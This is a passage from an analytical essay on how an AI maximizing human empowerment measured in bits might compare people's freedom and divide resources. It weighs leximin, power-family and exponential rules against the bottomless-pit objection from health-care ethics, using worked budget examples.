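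Learning about people can raise their scores too, since uncertainty in the model lowers measured empowerment. Salge and colleagues leave open how to tell a truly random situation from one the model doesn't yet describe well. A designer can reduce these dangers by training the model only to predict people accurately and by preventing the system's planner from changing the model. Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to find faults in the whole system, including this model.

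### The older debate about measuring freedom

Economists and philosophers ran into many of the same problems when they tried to measure freedom. Pattanaik and Xu, in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (1990), proposed three conditions for comparing the sets of options that people can choose from:

- All situations with only one option offer equal freedom.
- Two options offer more freedom than one of them alone.
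- Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change how they compare.

These conditions imply that one should measure freedom simply by counting options. The first means that having only tea offers as much freedom as having only coffee. The third then means that tea and water offer as much freedom as coffee and water. Repeating these steps shows that any two sets of the same size offer equal freedom, and the second condition implies that larger sets offer more.

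When the result of every action is certain, empowerment ranks situations the same way as Pattanaik and Xu's rule of counting options, because bits are the logarithm of the number of outcomes. The objections to counting therefore apply to empowerment as well. As *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) recounts, Pattanaik and Xu themselves pointed out that their rule counts adding an option almost identical to an existing one as more freedom. If a bus company paints half of its blue buses red, its passengers seem to gain a bit. Pattanaik and Xu later added a measure of how similar options are.

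Sen objected that measuring freedom by counting options ignores how good the options are. By that measure, three options a person finds terrible offer as much freedom as three they find excellent, and trivial options count as much as important ones. Requiring variety doesn't solve this. *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective* (2025) describes a set that has more options than another, and more diverse ones, even though each is worse than some option in the second set.

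This objection applies fully to bits, because empowerment and the plain count of attainable goals are both deliberately defined without reference to value. Song and colleagues make the same point about empowerment, noting that one strong job offer can be more useful in a salary negotiation than several poor ones.

The philosopher Patrick Suppes (1996) argued in *The nature and measurement of freedom* that freedom and uncertainty are inseparable, and proposed measuring freedom by the entropy rate, the average uncertainty about what comes next in a process. In *Rationality, habits and freedom*, he applied entropy to individual choice as well as to markets and elections. Rommeswinkel, in *Measuring Consumer Freedom*, derives Suppes's measure from axioms and applies it to data on what households buy, partly because people are hard to compare using utilitarian measures.

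Shopping records are easy to compare, but they show only what people did, not what they could have done. Someone who eats the same lunch every day from a menu of eight has no entropy in their choices, though they have 3 bits of empowerment over lunch. Entropy also can't distinguish deliberate variety from confusion. When Song and colleagues tested entropy measures on AI agents in the customer-service tasks, the more capable agents behaved less variedly, so entropy ranked them lower. Effective empowerment also depends on the choices a person actually makes, so it has part of the same problem with habits, but it counts variety only if the person's actions influence what happens.

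In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Freedom* (1995), the philosopher Ian Carter distinguishes being free to do a particular thing from having a certain amount of freedom overall. Many writers treat the first as a question of fact but use values to judge the second. Carter argues that this causes grave problems when comparing people's freedom, and that only a purely empirical measure of overall freedom can avoid them. If one person values travel and another values quiet, a measure based on each person's own values has no obvious common unit.

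This is probably the best argument for bits in the older debate. But *Ian Carter's non-evaluative theory of freedom and diversity*, a critique of Carter's view, identifies a difficulty. Both sides accept that a more diverse set of options gives more freedom, other things being equal, yet whether two options differ significantly seems to depend on values. The same is true of the red and blue buses, the genres of music, and the choice between counting Dora's rooms and counting her floors.

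### A shared list, percentages or weights

The simplest remedy is to use the same goals, time horizon and grid for everyone. Carla then can't score higher than Ben merely because the AI divides her favourite activities more finely than his. A shared list of goals still favours people whose interests it describes in detail, and a list drawn from what most people want may leave out what matters to a minority. But people can see a shared list and argue about it, whereas a separate model for each person would be very hard to check.

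Another option is to divide each person's bits by the most that person could have. Song and colleagues similarly compare AI agents' effective empowerment with the maximum their environment allows, and find that agents fall further short of it in more complex puzzles. The ratio is a good measure of how fully an agent uses its environment but a poor measure of need, because a low maximum is often the disadvantage that the AI should address.

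Suppose Ana can have at most 2 bits and Carla at most 10. If Ana has 2 and Carla has 5, Ana is at 100% of her maximum and Carla is at 50%. Leximin applied to these percentages would help Carla, although she has 32 effective options and Ana has 4. One bit is half of Ana's maximum and a tenth of Carla's, so a sum of percentages gives Ana's bits five times the weight of Carla's until Ana reaches her maximum, and gives her nothing more after that.

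An AI can also change the maximum. If it counts the rooms a person can reach within ten minutes, Dora, in a building without a lift, already has the 4 bits available to her, so she is at 100%. Finding a way to install a lift would raise her maximum to 5 bits, and her score would fall to 80% until the lift worked. A plan that prevented Carla from ever exceeding 5 bits would raise her score from 50% to 100%. Fixing everyone's maximum in advance removes these incentives but treats present disabilities as permanent. If the maximum includes everything future technology might make possible, it may be almost the same for everyone, so dividing by it changes little.

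Dividing by fixed maximums can change the result under the plain sum, the exponential rule and leximin, but not under the product of bits.

Weighting goals by importance deals more directly with trivial options. If each of the 16 music genres gets a sixteenth of the weight of an ordinary goal, Carla goes back to 0 bits and Ben keeps his 2. Heitzig and Potham suggest that an AI could form beliefs about people's actual goals and replace the plain sum over goals with an average weighted by those beliefs. Such an AI would fall between one that only empowers people and one that helps them get what they want.

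If the weights differ from person to person, comparing people's bits means something different. An average of numbers between 0 and 1 can't exceed 1, so nobody can have more than 0 bits. Someone who wants only a cup of tea and can have it gets the same maximum score as someone who can attain any goal they like. A prisoner who has given up every hope except dinner would seem as powerful as a free person. The measure would then lose much of what made power an attractive alternative to satisfaction.

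Shared weights avoid this but require agreement about which goals matter most. Heitzig and Potham note that a list of fundamental capabilities is hard to compile. Even so, a rough public list with shared weights seems better than the other remedies, because its value judgements are visible and apply to everyone.

An AI could also make only comparisons that hold under several reasonable ways of measuring power. Someone locked in a room on the ground floor has 0 bits under all three measurements in the table, and Emil always has at least 1, so the AI can conclude that the locked-up person has less power than Emil. It can't rank Dora and Emil this way and would need other evidence. The forum post suggests interviews and people's own reports. Dora, for example, could say whether she needs to go upstairs.

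## When people who are very costly to help absorb everything

Even an AI that could compare everyone's power without error would have to decide how much to give people whose power takes vast resources to raise. Maximizing the plain sum of bits gives nothing to the hard-to-help person in the budget example. Giving strong priority to the least powerful can do the opposite, so that a few people who gain little from vast resources receive nearly all of them. Philosophers call this the bottomless-pit objection.

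### From Rawls to health care

The economist Kenneth Arrow described an early version of this problem in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice* (1973), a review of Rawls's book. He imagined medical procedures that keep people "barely alive but with little satisfaction" and cost so much that everyone else becomes poor. Maximin seems to require such procedures, because the patients are the worst off and gain a little from them.

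Rawls had considered this problem and thought it would not arise in practice. He assumed that society is "close-knit", so that when the prospects of better-off people improve, those of the worst off improve too. Arrow thought this was clearly false, since a government can cut welfare payments and top income tax rates at the same time. He added that if it were true, maximin and maximizing the sum of utilities would lead to the same policies. Arrow's objection is convincing, and it also applies to the budget example, where what the AI spends on the other thousand people does nothing for the person who is costly to help.

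The legal scholar Mark Stein thinks that Arrow's example is a stronger objection to theories that equalise welfare than to Rawls. Stein (2009) explains in *Nussbaum* that Rawls compares people's resources, so a very ill person with a good income is not among the worst off. Power is more like welfare, because it depends on what people can do with their resources. An illness can leave someone with very little power even if they have plenty of money. Arrow's objection therefore applies more directly to a leximin AI than to Rawls.

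The objection soon became a standard problem in the ethics of health care. Stein quotes the legal scholar Charles Fried, who wrote in 1978 that there is "literally no end to the drain on resources that medicine might represent". Even a society that had paid for every existing treatment could spend more on research into treatments that don't exist yet. Norman Daniels compared this problem to a bottomless pit in 1981. In *Equity of Access to Health Care* (1982), he acknowledged that he had to show that his own theory avoided it. His theory holds that health care matters because illness narrows the range of life plans a person can reasonably pursue. That range resembles individual power, so a duty to restore it could lead to the same endless spending.

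Theories without a leximin rule can have this problem too. The philosopher David Braybrooke argued that social policy should above all meet people's needs. MacIntosh points out in *The Mutual Limitation of Needs as Bases of Moral Entitlements* that the need for life-sustaining technology could then use up the resources for every other need. Stein finds the same fault in Martha Nussbaum's theory, which guarantees everyone a minimum level of certain capabilities, including the ability to live a normal lifespan. Some people could not reach that level even with all the world's resources, but one more doctor, hospital or research project could often bring them slightly closer.

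### Large costs and endless costs

Some people are costly to help but need only limited resources. For example, an expensive operation may restore all of a person's power, and the spending then ends. If nothing can help a person at all, even a leximin AI spends nothing on them.

The objection concerns people who can always gain a little more, but by smaller and smaller amounts. Stein finds the image of a bottomless pit slightly misleading because someone filling a truly bottomless pit would make no progress. He also notes that diminishing returns alone are not a problem. The second million dollars spent on reducing infant mortality may save fewer lives than the first and still do more good than it would elsewhere. The problem arises when a claim can never be fully met and a theory requires more spending on it long after the spending has stopped doing much good.

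An AI may find it hard to tell a tiny gain from no gain, since it will rarely be certain that a treatment can't work. Suppose it thinks an experimental treatment has a one-in-a-billion chance of giving Ana 1 bit of power, which raises her expected power by a billionth of a bit. If she is the worst-off person and the AI applies leximin to expected power, this tiny gain counts for more than any gain to people who are better off. The AI may therefore spend resources without limit on someone whom nobody can help, because it is never quite sure that treatment will fail.

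### How cost affects spending in the power family

Rules with finite weights can also direct most of a budget to people who need many resources for each bit, depending on the inequality aversion, ε. Suppose Ana and Ben receive equal resources, but Ana needs twice as many for each bit, so she has half as many bits. Another unit of resources gives her half as many bits as it would give Ben, but in the power family, the same small gain counts 2^ε times as much for someone with half as many bits. The unit is therefore worth 2^ε / 2, or 2^(ε−1), times as much if the AI spends it on Ana rather than Ben.

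At ε = 1, the two effects cancel and equal spending is best, as with the product of bits. At ε = 2, the unit is worth twice as much spent on Ana as on Ben, so the AI should spend more on her. At ε = 0.5, it is worth about 0.7 times as much, so the AI should spend less on her.

The same reasoning gives a formula for any number of people who start at 0 bits and have constant costs. A person whose cost per bit is c and who receives r units ends up with r/c bits. The value of their next unit is

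(1/c) × (c/r)^ε = c^(ε−1) / r^ε

In the best division, this value is the same for everyone, because otherwise the AI could do better by moving a unit from one person to another. For any ε above zero, it follows that

spending on a person is proportional to c^((ε−1)/ε)

People who are more costly to help receive fewer resources when ε is below 1, because the exponent is negative, and more when ε is above 1, because it is positive. As ε increases, the exponent approaches 1, so spending becomes proportional to cost and everyone ends up with the same number of bits, as under leximin.

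The table applies this formula to the budget example, with 100,000 units to divide between the costly person and the thousand others. The shares are the same for any budget.

| Rule | Costly person's share of the budget | Costly person's bits | Bits for each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.5 | 0.00001% | 0.000001 | 100 |
| ε = 1 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 99.9 |
| ε = 2 | 9% | 0.9 | 90.9 |
| ε = 5 | 61% | 6.1 | 38.7 |
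| Leximin | 91% | 9.1 | 9.1 |

Many people would find the result at ε = 2 acceptable, since the others each give up about 9 of their 100 bits and the costly person gets nearly one. But no value of ε above 1 reliably protects the others against extreme costs. If the costly person needed 100 million units per bit, their share at ε = 2 would be 91%. The others would have 9.1 bits each, and the costly person would have less than a thousandth of a bit. At ε = 1, the costly person's share would stay at 0.1% whatever the cost.

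This is awkward for designers who accept Fleurbaey and Zambrano's argument that ε should be above 1 to protect people from near-total sacrifice. Within the power family, every ε that provides this protection also directs more resources to people who are harder to help. When ε is above 1, the total value of all the power a person could still gain is limited, but the loss as their power approaches zero bits is unlimited. This protects Ana when she has little power, but it also lets her needs outweigh everyone else's gains.

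How the AI splits the budget also depends heavily on how much empowerment people start with. If everyone in the example already has 1 bit, an AI with ε = 2 spends nothing on the person who is costly to help until the others have 100 bits each, which takes 99,000 units. After that, the costly person gets 9% of every further unit.

### The exponential rule's threshold

Under the exponential rule at ξ = 1, each bit of power a person gains halves the value of their next one. At the start, a unit gives one of the thousand 10,000 times as much power as it would give the person who is hardest to help, so the AI helps only the thousand. That person gets nothing until the next bit for each of the thousand is worth 1/10,000 of its starting value. This happens once each of them has gained log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3, bits, which takes about 13,300 units in total.

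From then on, the AI keeps the gap at 13.3 bits. Giving everyone one more bit takes 11,000 units, of which 10,000 go to the person who is hardest to help. That person therefore gets 91% of every further unit, just as under leximin.

| Budget in units | Costly person's share | Costly person's bits | Bits for each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0% | 0 | 10 |
| 20,000 | 31% | 0.6 | 13.9 |
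| 100,000 | 79% | 7.9 | 21.2 |
| 1 million | 90% | 89.7 | 103.0 |

The exponential rule can fail in both ways. When the budget is small, it gives the person who is very costly to help as little as the plain sum does, and when the budget is large, it gives them almost as much as leximin does.

Neglect of this kind has happened in health policy. Daniels (1998), in *Distributive Justice and the Use of Summary Measures of Population Health Status*, describes a list of treatments that a commission in Oregon published in 1990, ranked by costs and benefits. Capping a tooth came above removing an appendix. An appendectomy can save a life, but it cost about $4,000, and the same money could cap many teeth. (Some critics blamed the commission's crude figures.)

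Changing ξ moves the threshold at which the costly person starts to receive help, but not the share they get after that. The threshold is about 6,600 units at ξ = 2 and about 1,300 at ξ = 10, and in both cases they get 91% of the rest. Needing more units per bit delays the threshold only a little. If the costly person needed 10 million units per bit, the others would first reach about 23 bits each, and the costly person would then get 99.99% of every further unit.

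A defender of the rule can point out that each of the others already has 13.3 bits by then, or 10,000 effective options, while the person who is costly to help has one. Anyone who thinks a fourteenth bit adds little to a person's life may be happy for the AI to use its remaining resources on somebody who has no choice at all.

All these figures assume a constant cost per bit. Suppose instead that the cost per option is constant, again at 10,000 units for the costly person and 1 unit for anyone else. At ξ = 1, the AI then brings the others to 100 options each before it helps the costly person, who gets only 9% of every further unit. Under leximin, the costly person's share is still 91%. Heitzig and Potham expect their objective to make an AI allocate resources "fairly and sustainably", but whether it does so for costly people depends heavily on how the cost of helping them rises as they gain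 options.

### Gains that shrink forever

Fried and Stein had in mind gains that shrink but never end, whereas the costly person in the budget example keeps gaining at the same rate. Suppose instead that this person can never have more than 1 bit, and that every 10,000 units halve the remaining distance to that limit. The first 10,000 units bring them to half a bit, and the next 10,000 to three-quarters. Each of the thousand others still gains 1 bit per unit, and the AI has a million units.

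| Rule | Costly person's share | Costly person's bits | Bits for each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 1 | 0.1% | 0.06 | 999 |
| ε = 2 | 6% | 0.98 | 940 |
| ε = 5 | 33% | almost 1 | 669 |
| Exponential, ξ = 1 | 90% | almost 1 | 104 |
| Leximin | 99.9% | almost 1 | almost 1 |

The last row is Arrow's example in numbers. Everyone has less than 1 bit, although the AI could have given each of the others more than 900 bits and still brought the costly person very close to their limit.

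The exponential rule does surprisingly badly here too. The first 100,000 units bring the costly person within a thousandth of a bit of the limit, but the AI spends almost 800,000 more on them. Each further 10,000 units halve what the next unit can do for the costly person, while each further bit for the others halves the value of their next bit, so the value of helping the costly person and the value of helping the others decline together. The costly person therefore gets 91% of every further unit, however large the budget is. If the costly person's gains shrank more slowly, they would get even more.

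The power family handles shrinking gains much better, because the value of the others' next bit falls more slowly as they gain power. At any finite ε, the costly person's share in this example eventually falls towards zero as the budget grows. At ε = 2, that share is only about 0.03% of a budget of a billion units. A designer who is mainly worried about bottomless pits therefore has a strong reason to prefer a power rule with a moderate ε to the exponential rule.

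### Slow devices and noisy data

Engineers have encountered both kinds of problem. *Performance Anomaly of 802.11b* (Heusse, Rousseau and colleagues, 2003) describes the Wi-Fi version. On the networks studied, a device with a good signal sent data at 11 megabits per second, while one with a poor signal might drop to 1. The network gave every device the same long-run chance of sending the next packet, so devices with packets of equal size had roughly the same throughput. A single device transmitting at 1 megabit per second could reduce every other device's throughput to less than 1 megabit per second.

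A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose one fast and one slow device share the network and nothing else takes up time. If they get equal speeds, each receives 0.92 megabits per second, and the slow device uses 92% of the airtime. If they get equal airtime, the fast device receives 5.5 megabits per second and the slow one 0.5. Leximin gives the devices equal speeds, while maximizing the product of their speeds gives them equal airtime. Switching from leximin to the product therefore speeds up the fast device but cuts the slow one's speed by almost half, much as happened in Høiland-Jørgensen and colleagues' tests.

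In the Wi-Fi problem, the slow device needs only 11 times as much airtime as a fast one for the same data, so the problem is not a true bottomless pit. But it shows that when only a few people or devices share a resource, a moderate difference in how much of it each one needs can cause a lot of harm.

Machine-learning researchers have encountered a close version of this problem. Standard training reduces a model's average error, so the model may perform badly on a small group of cases. Worst-group training tries to prevent this by minimizing the error on whichever group has the highest error, which is a form of maximin. But if many of a group's examples have wrong labels, or its text is inherently hard to predict, even the best possible model will make many errors on it. That group then continues to have the highest error, and training keeps concentrating on it.

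Suppose the error on a noisy group can't fall below 30%. Worst-group training then selects a model with errors of 30% on that group and 25% on another over one with errors of 30.1% and 5%, even though the second is almost as good for the noisy group and far better for the other.

Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) dealt with this problem in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*. They trained language models to do well on an unfavourable mixture of topics. Because some topics are harder to predict than others, they compared the model's error with a simpler model's. When they trained on a mixture of news and Yelp reviews and tested on reviews alone, their method lowered perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by 5.5 points compared with standard training. Agarwal and Zhang (2022) proved in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*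 that minimizing the worst error does not ensure that a model comes close to the best achievable result in every setting.

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) later used a similar comparison in *DoReMi*, a method for choosing how much of each kind of text to include in a language model's training data. DoReMi raised average accuracy on a set of tasks by 6.5 percentage points over the default mixture and reached the default's accuracy in 2.6 times fewer training steps. These figures support the method as a whole, because the researchers did not set out to measure how much harm irreducible error causes.

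The comparison between mislabelled examples and people is limited, because neglecting the examples wrongs nobody, while a person whom an AI neglects may have a strong complaint even if helping them is inefficient.

### Could a capable AI lower the costs?

A defender of strong priority can reply that bottomless pits are rare. The philosopher Sophia Wong, writing about cognitive disability in *Cognitive Disabilities and the Scope of Contractualist Justice*, argues that the objection assumes that help is very unlikely to succeed and that whatever one person receives is lost to everyone else. Both assumptions are often wrong. Doctors once predicted that children with Down syndrome would never learn to walk, talk or dress themselves, but one grew up to act in a television series and publish an autobiography. Classrooms designed for pupils with disabilities may also be easier for other pupils to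 use. In the budget example, the conflict would disappear if every 10,000 units spent on the costly person also gave each of the others 10 bits.

Wong accepts that her points leave some cases of critical health care unresolved. For these she answers instead that a just society may be "shockingly expensive" and that justice takes priority over efficiency. This is a good reply to someone who only wants more economic growth, but it is less persuasive when the resources could give many other people more control over their own lives.

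Daniels reports that few people want to give the worst off absolute priority in such cases. In informal polls, students and health professionals had to choose between treating the worst-off patients and producing the largest total benefit. Only very small minorities always chose the same option. Most wanted to help the worst off first but changed their minds when those patients would benefit very little.

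People who are costly to help can also absorb much of the budget without extreme costs if there are enough of them. If 1% of the population need 100 times as many units per bit as everyone else, they receive about half the budget under leximin and about 9% at ε = 2. A single person who needs 10,000 times as many units per bit as anyone else would receive only 1% under leximin if there were a million others. Such a person would take a large share only if the group were small or their costs kept rising.

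A capable AI might use research to reduce the resources needed to help such people. Suppose it has 100,000 units in total, and spending 20,000 on research would cut what the hardest person to help needs from 10,000 units per bit to 100. Under leximin, the AI would do the research, because everyone would end up with 72.7 bits instead of 9.1. Under the exponential rule at ξ = 1, it would be willing to spend up to 81,000 units on the research. An AI that maximises the plain sum would spend nothing, and even at ε = 2 it would spend at most about 15,700 units. Strong priority for the worst off therefore gives an AI a much stronger reason to look for ways to help that use fewer resources.

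But research can also become a bottomless pit, as Fried recognized. If each project has only a tiny chance of success, there will always be another one to try, and a leximin AI would have to keep trying. New technology can also make it possible to help someone who was previously beyond help, but only a little and at enormous cost. The procedures in Arrow's example are expensive because doctors can now keep very ill people alive but cannot yet cure them.

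Progress that lowers everyone's costs by the same factor may not help either, because shares under the power family and leximin depend only on how costs compare between people. If every cost falls to a tenth, everyone gets ten times as many bits, but the costly person's share stays the same. Under the exponential rule, the same fall has the effect of a budget ten times as large. With a budget of 10,000 units and ξ = 1, it would raise the costly person's share from zero to 79%.

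## Ways to limit the claims of the most costly, and objections to them

If research can't lower the cost of helping someone, a designer may want to limit how much the AI spends on them. Philosophers have proposed several limits, and most avoid the worst results in the budget example by leaving someone with very little power.

### Stopping at enough

Sufficientarians hold that priority for worse-off people should end once they have enough. Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known statement of this view in 1987. *Is Harry Frankfurt's “Doctrine of Sufficiency” Sufficient?* explains that by "enough" he meant a level at which a person can reasonably be content, which depends on that person's aims and not on what others have. An AI would have to know people's aims to apply this standard, but empowerment-based assistance is designed to work without that knowledge. A single threshold in bits for everyone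 is easier to use. One way to set it comes from Roger Crisp, who, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, places the threshold at the point above which we no longer feel compassion, since we feel compassion for the poor but not for rich people who have less than the super-rich.

Suppose the threshold is 3 bits, or 8 effective options. In the budget example, bringing the thousand others to this level takes 3,000 units, and bringing the costly person there takes 30,000. With 100,000 units, the AI does both and has 67,000 left for the others. The costly person ends up with 3 bits and the others with 70 on average. The costly person receives 30% of the budget, compared with 91% under leximin, and would receive only 3% of a budget of a million units.

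On Crisp's version, only the total matters above the threshold, so the others have 70 bits only on average. The AI could just as well give all 67,000 units to one person. The encyclopedia reports a similar objection about lifespans. If 100 years is enough, then on this view a world where half the people live 300 years and half live 100 is as good as one where everyone lives 200. A concave rule above the threshold would rank the equal world higher, but it would also let the costly person's claims continue past 3 bits.

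The larger problem arises when a person can't reach the threshold. Suppose again that the costly person can never have more than 1 bit, and that every 10,000 units halve the remaining distance to that limit. With a million units, the AI spends 3,000 on the others and 997,000 on this person, nearly all of it for tiny gains. The others stay at 3 bits each, when they could have had about 900 each.

Widerquist (2010), in *How the Sufficiency Minimum Becomes a Social Maximum*, argues that this would happen to whole societies. He assumes that a society can give every healthy person enough income, that no amount of spending can prevent every serious illness and accident, and that more spending would always prevent some. If a small loss to people above the threshold can never outweigh a serious harm to someone below it, the society must lower its speed limit by one mile per hour, because this burdens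 drivers only slightly and saves a few people from injury. The same argument then applies to the next mile per hour. The society can stop only when the roads are completely safe, cars have disappeared, or lowering the limit further would damage the economy so much that it would push more people below the threshold than it would save.

Crisp supports his view with a choice between relieving the severe pain of a few people and giving a chocolate each to a great many rich people. Widerquist replies that lorries delivering chocolate sometimes hit people, so anyone who never prefers chocolate to pain relief would have to close the chocolate industry. Crisp's example is persuasive as a single choice, but small losses add up when a society or an AI makes the same choice repeatedly.

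A sufficientarian could leave out illness and accidents and guarantee only income. Widerquist thinks that Rawls can do something like this, because his principle concerns the benefits of cooperation, but that sufficientarians can't, because they care about how people's lives go. Leaving out illness would make even less sense for an AI that measures power. Another suggestion is two thresholds, where getting people up to the low one has strong priority and nothing above the high one matters. The high threshold then becomes the maximum for everybody, and below it many small gains can again outweigh a large loss. Widerquist concludes that small benefits to people above the threshold must have some weight, even though enough chocolates will then sometimes outweigh pain relief.

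The AI could also count how many people reach the threshold. It would then devote no resources to someone who can't reach it, but Yitzhak Benbaji's *The Doctrine of Sufficiency* (2005) calls this version obviously unacceptable. If two people can't reach the threshold, it makes no difference on this view whether one of them dies in pain at age ten.

Benbaji's *Sufficiency or Priority?* describes a weaker view, in which the extra weight for worse-off people shrinks to zero as they approach the threshold. This prevents endless spending, but it can leave the person in the budget example without help. A unit of the budget can always give one bit, with a weight of 1, to someone else who is above the threshold. The same unit gives that person only a ten-thousandth of a bit, so the AI helps them only if their first bit has a weight of more than 10,000.

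### Equal shares and caps

A cap limits what the AI may spend on any one person. The strictest cap that still uses the whole budget is an equal share for everyone, which is also what maximising the product of bits gives in the budget example. If the cap were ten times an equal share, a leximin AI with 100,000 units would spend 999 of them on the costly person, who would have 0.1 bits, while the others would have 99 bits each. If the cap were a hundred times an equal share, the costly person would have 1 bit and the others 90 each. A cap also limits how much of the budget a group can take. If 1% of the population is costly to help and the cap is ten times an equal share, the group can't take more than 10% of the budget.

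Sen's complaint about the disabled person and the pleasure-wizard also applies to caps, because a cap does not account for differences in need where they are greatest. A cap also rules out large single expenses, however much good they would do. With a cap of 999 units, the AI would have to refuse an operation that requires 1,500 and restores all of someone's power, yet it could spend 999 on a treatment that does almost nothing.

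The AI could instead limit the resources it uses for each further bit. John, Millum and Wasserman (2016) note in *How to Allocate Scarce Health Resources Without Discriminating Against People with Disabilities* that the body that assesses new treatments for the health service in England and Wales relies largely on such a limit. Suppose the AI's limit is 100,000 units per bit. For the person who can never have more than 1 bit, it uses about 28,000 units, which gives them 0.86 bits, and then stops because any further gain would take more than 100,000 units per bit.

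This handles shrinking gains better than a cap on the total does. But it doesn't limit the resources that go to somebody who always needs 10,000 units per bit, and it gives nothing to somebody who always needs 200,000, however little power they have.

### The insurance people would have bought

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed basing the limit on hypothetical insurance choices rather than a formula. He asked what insurance people would buy if they all had the same wealth and knew how common each disability was, but not their own risk. Disabled people should receive what that insurance would have paid, he argued, with taxes taking the place of premiums.

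Suppose everyone has 100 units of resources and a 1% risk of an illness. A healthy person needs 1 unit per bit of empowerment, and an ill person needs 20. Without insurance, people have 100 bits if they stay healthy and 5 if they fall ill. The insurer makes no profit, so each unit of premium buys a payout of 100 units. How much cover people want depends on how cautious they are. In the table, caution is represented by the ε of the power family, applied to each person's own possible futures.

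| Caution | Premium | Payout if ill | Bits if healthy | Bits if ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 5 |
| ε = 2 | 3.4 | 336 | 96.6 | 21.6 |
| ε = 5 | 9.1 | 908 | 90.9 | 49.9 |
| Unlimited | 16 | 1,597 | 84 | 84 |

The resulting divisions are the same as those of an AI that applies the power family to the whole population. Each person faces the same odds, so the policy that is best for one of them also gives the best average across all of them. Hypothetical insurance therefore replaces the question of how much priority the worst off should have with the question of how cautious people are about their own lives. An advantage of the new question is that researchers can study it by observing what people do.

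It also suggests an argument against some of the formulas. If the costly person in the budget example needed 100 million units per bit, an ε of 2 would direct 91% of the budget to them. This is like each of the 1,001 people paying about 91% of everything they had to insure against a one-in-1,001 risk, which hardly anyone would do.

The main objection is that people may sensibly buy little insurance against a condition in which money does little good. At ε = 1 they buy none, and less cautious people would even accept fewer resources if ill to have more if healthy, because each unit gives them more power when they are healthy. The person who falls ill is then the worst off and gets no help because they are hard to help. A defender can answer that everyone faced the same risk with the same wealth, and that the ill person would also have declined the insurance. But that person never made the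 choice, and it is hard to see why it should bind them.

Peter Singer and several colleagues reached a similar result about saving lives. Suppose doctors can save only one of two people, one in full health and the other with a quality of life of 0.55, where full health is 1.0. Someone with an equal chance of being either would want the doctors to save the healthier one, because survival would then mean a better life. John and colleagues reply that the choice is between whole lives. If both people are 40 and would live to 80, saving the healthier one leaves them with the equivalent of 80 and 22 healthy years, while saving the other leaves them with 40 and 44. A person who maximises the average chooses the first pair, but a cautious person might well choose the second. The two pairs have the same product, so within the power family a person with an ε of 1 is indifferent between them, and anyone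 with a higher ε prefers the second.

### Letting only comparable gains add up

Frances Kamm and Alex Voorhoeve have defended limited aggregation, the view that small gains to many people can't outweigh a large loss to one person, but gains of a comparable size can. An AI might count a gain only if it is at least a tenth as large as the largest gain anyone else could get. Then a million people gaining a tenth of a bit each couldn't outweigh Ana gaining 5 bits, but ten people gaining 1 bit each could.

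How this affects a person who is very costly to help depends on how the AI divides up its decisions. Suppose a million others each gain 1 bit per unit, and the costly person is again someone who can never have more than 1 bit. If the AI decides what to do with 10,000 units at once, it can give the costly person half a bit or each of the others a hundredth of a bit. The hundredths are too small to count against half a bit, so the costly person gets the resources. The next two blocks of 10,000 units also go to them, which brings them to 0.875 bits. A fourth block would add only a sixteenth of a bit, which is small enough for the others' hundredths to count, so the spending on the costly person stops. But if the AI decides unit by unit, each unit could give one of the others a whole bit, so the costly person's tiny gain doesn't count and they get nothing.

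John and colleagues find a similar weakness in John Harris's proposal to save as many lives as possible before improving any. If seven procedures keep Ahmed alive for 20 years, and one procedure keeps Belin alive for as long at the same total price, it is unclear whether treating Ahmed counts as saving one life or seven.

Limited aggregation can also make a choice depend on options the AI rejects. Suppose plan X gives 100 people half a bit each, and plan Y gives five people 4 bits each. Half a bit is more than a tenth of 4, so all the gains count, and the AI chooses X because it gives 50 bits in total and Y gives 20. Then add plan Z, which gives Ana 8 bits. Half a bit is less than a tenth of 8, so the gains under X no longer count. Y's total of 20 bits is more than Z's 8, so adding Z makes the AI switch from X to Y.

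If the AI compares plans only in pairs, its rankings can form a cycle instead. John and colleagues describe a series of options that starts with saving one life, then sparing two people lifelong severe pain, then sparing four people slightly less pain for slightly less time, and so on down to preventing a vast number of headaches. Each option seems better than the one before, but few people would let someone die to prevent headaches.

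They apply this objection to Kamm's procedure for saving lives. Two patients need the same treatment to survive, one normally healthy and the other in chronically poor health, so the staff decide to toss a coin. A third patient then arrives who is as unwell as the second, but the treatment would cure this patient completely as well as save their life. Under Kamm's procedure, the staff send the second patient away and toss the coin between the other two, and the healthy patient wins. The second patient has lost an even chance of survival because the third patient arrived, even though the third patient didn't get the treatment either.

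Kamm answers that such cases show a flaw in the usual ban on this kind of dependence, or in how the ban is usually read. It makes some sense for a claim to lose force when somebody with far more at stake appears. The practical risk is greater for an AI, because anyone who can add plans to its list can change what it does, even with plans they don't expect it to adopt.

### Moderate priority and the QALY trap

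Health economists often measure benefits in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A year in full health counts as 1, and a year in worse health counts as less. To illustrate a problem they call the QALY trap, John and colleagues score a year with paraplegia at 0.55, a figure they don't endorse. Suppose Valentina and Deepak both need a liver transplant and would live for 20 years with one. Valentina is otherwise healthy and would gain 20 QALYs. Deepak is paraplegic and would gain 11, so maximising QALYs means saving Valentina. Many people consider this discrimination. But if a year with paraplegia counted as much as a year in full health, curing paraplegia would count as no benefit.

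An AI that added up people's bits over their lifetimes would have the same problem. It would count saving someone with 10 bits for more than saving someone with 4, and could avoid this only by treating the extra 6 bits as worthless.

John and colleagues recommend moderate prioritarianism, which weighs the size of a benefit against how badly off the recipient would otherwise be over a whole life. In their example, Cecile and Roberto are both 40 and would live another 40 years if treated. Cecile is in full health, and a congenital disease halves Roberto's quality of life. Treating Cecile leaves her with 80 QALYs and him with 20. Treating Roberto leaves both with 40. They would treat Roberto, although the total is 20 QALYs lower. If treatment gave Roberto only four more years, raising his QALYs from 20 to 22, they would treat Cecile.

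Within the power family, these two judgements require an ε between 1 and about 3.1. At ε = 1 the two treatments in the original case are equally good, and above 3.1 Roberto gets priority even for his 2 QALYs. That range excludes the plain sum and anything close to leximin, but a bottomless pit is still possible at any ε above 1.

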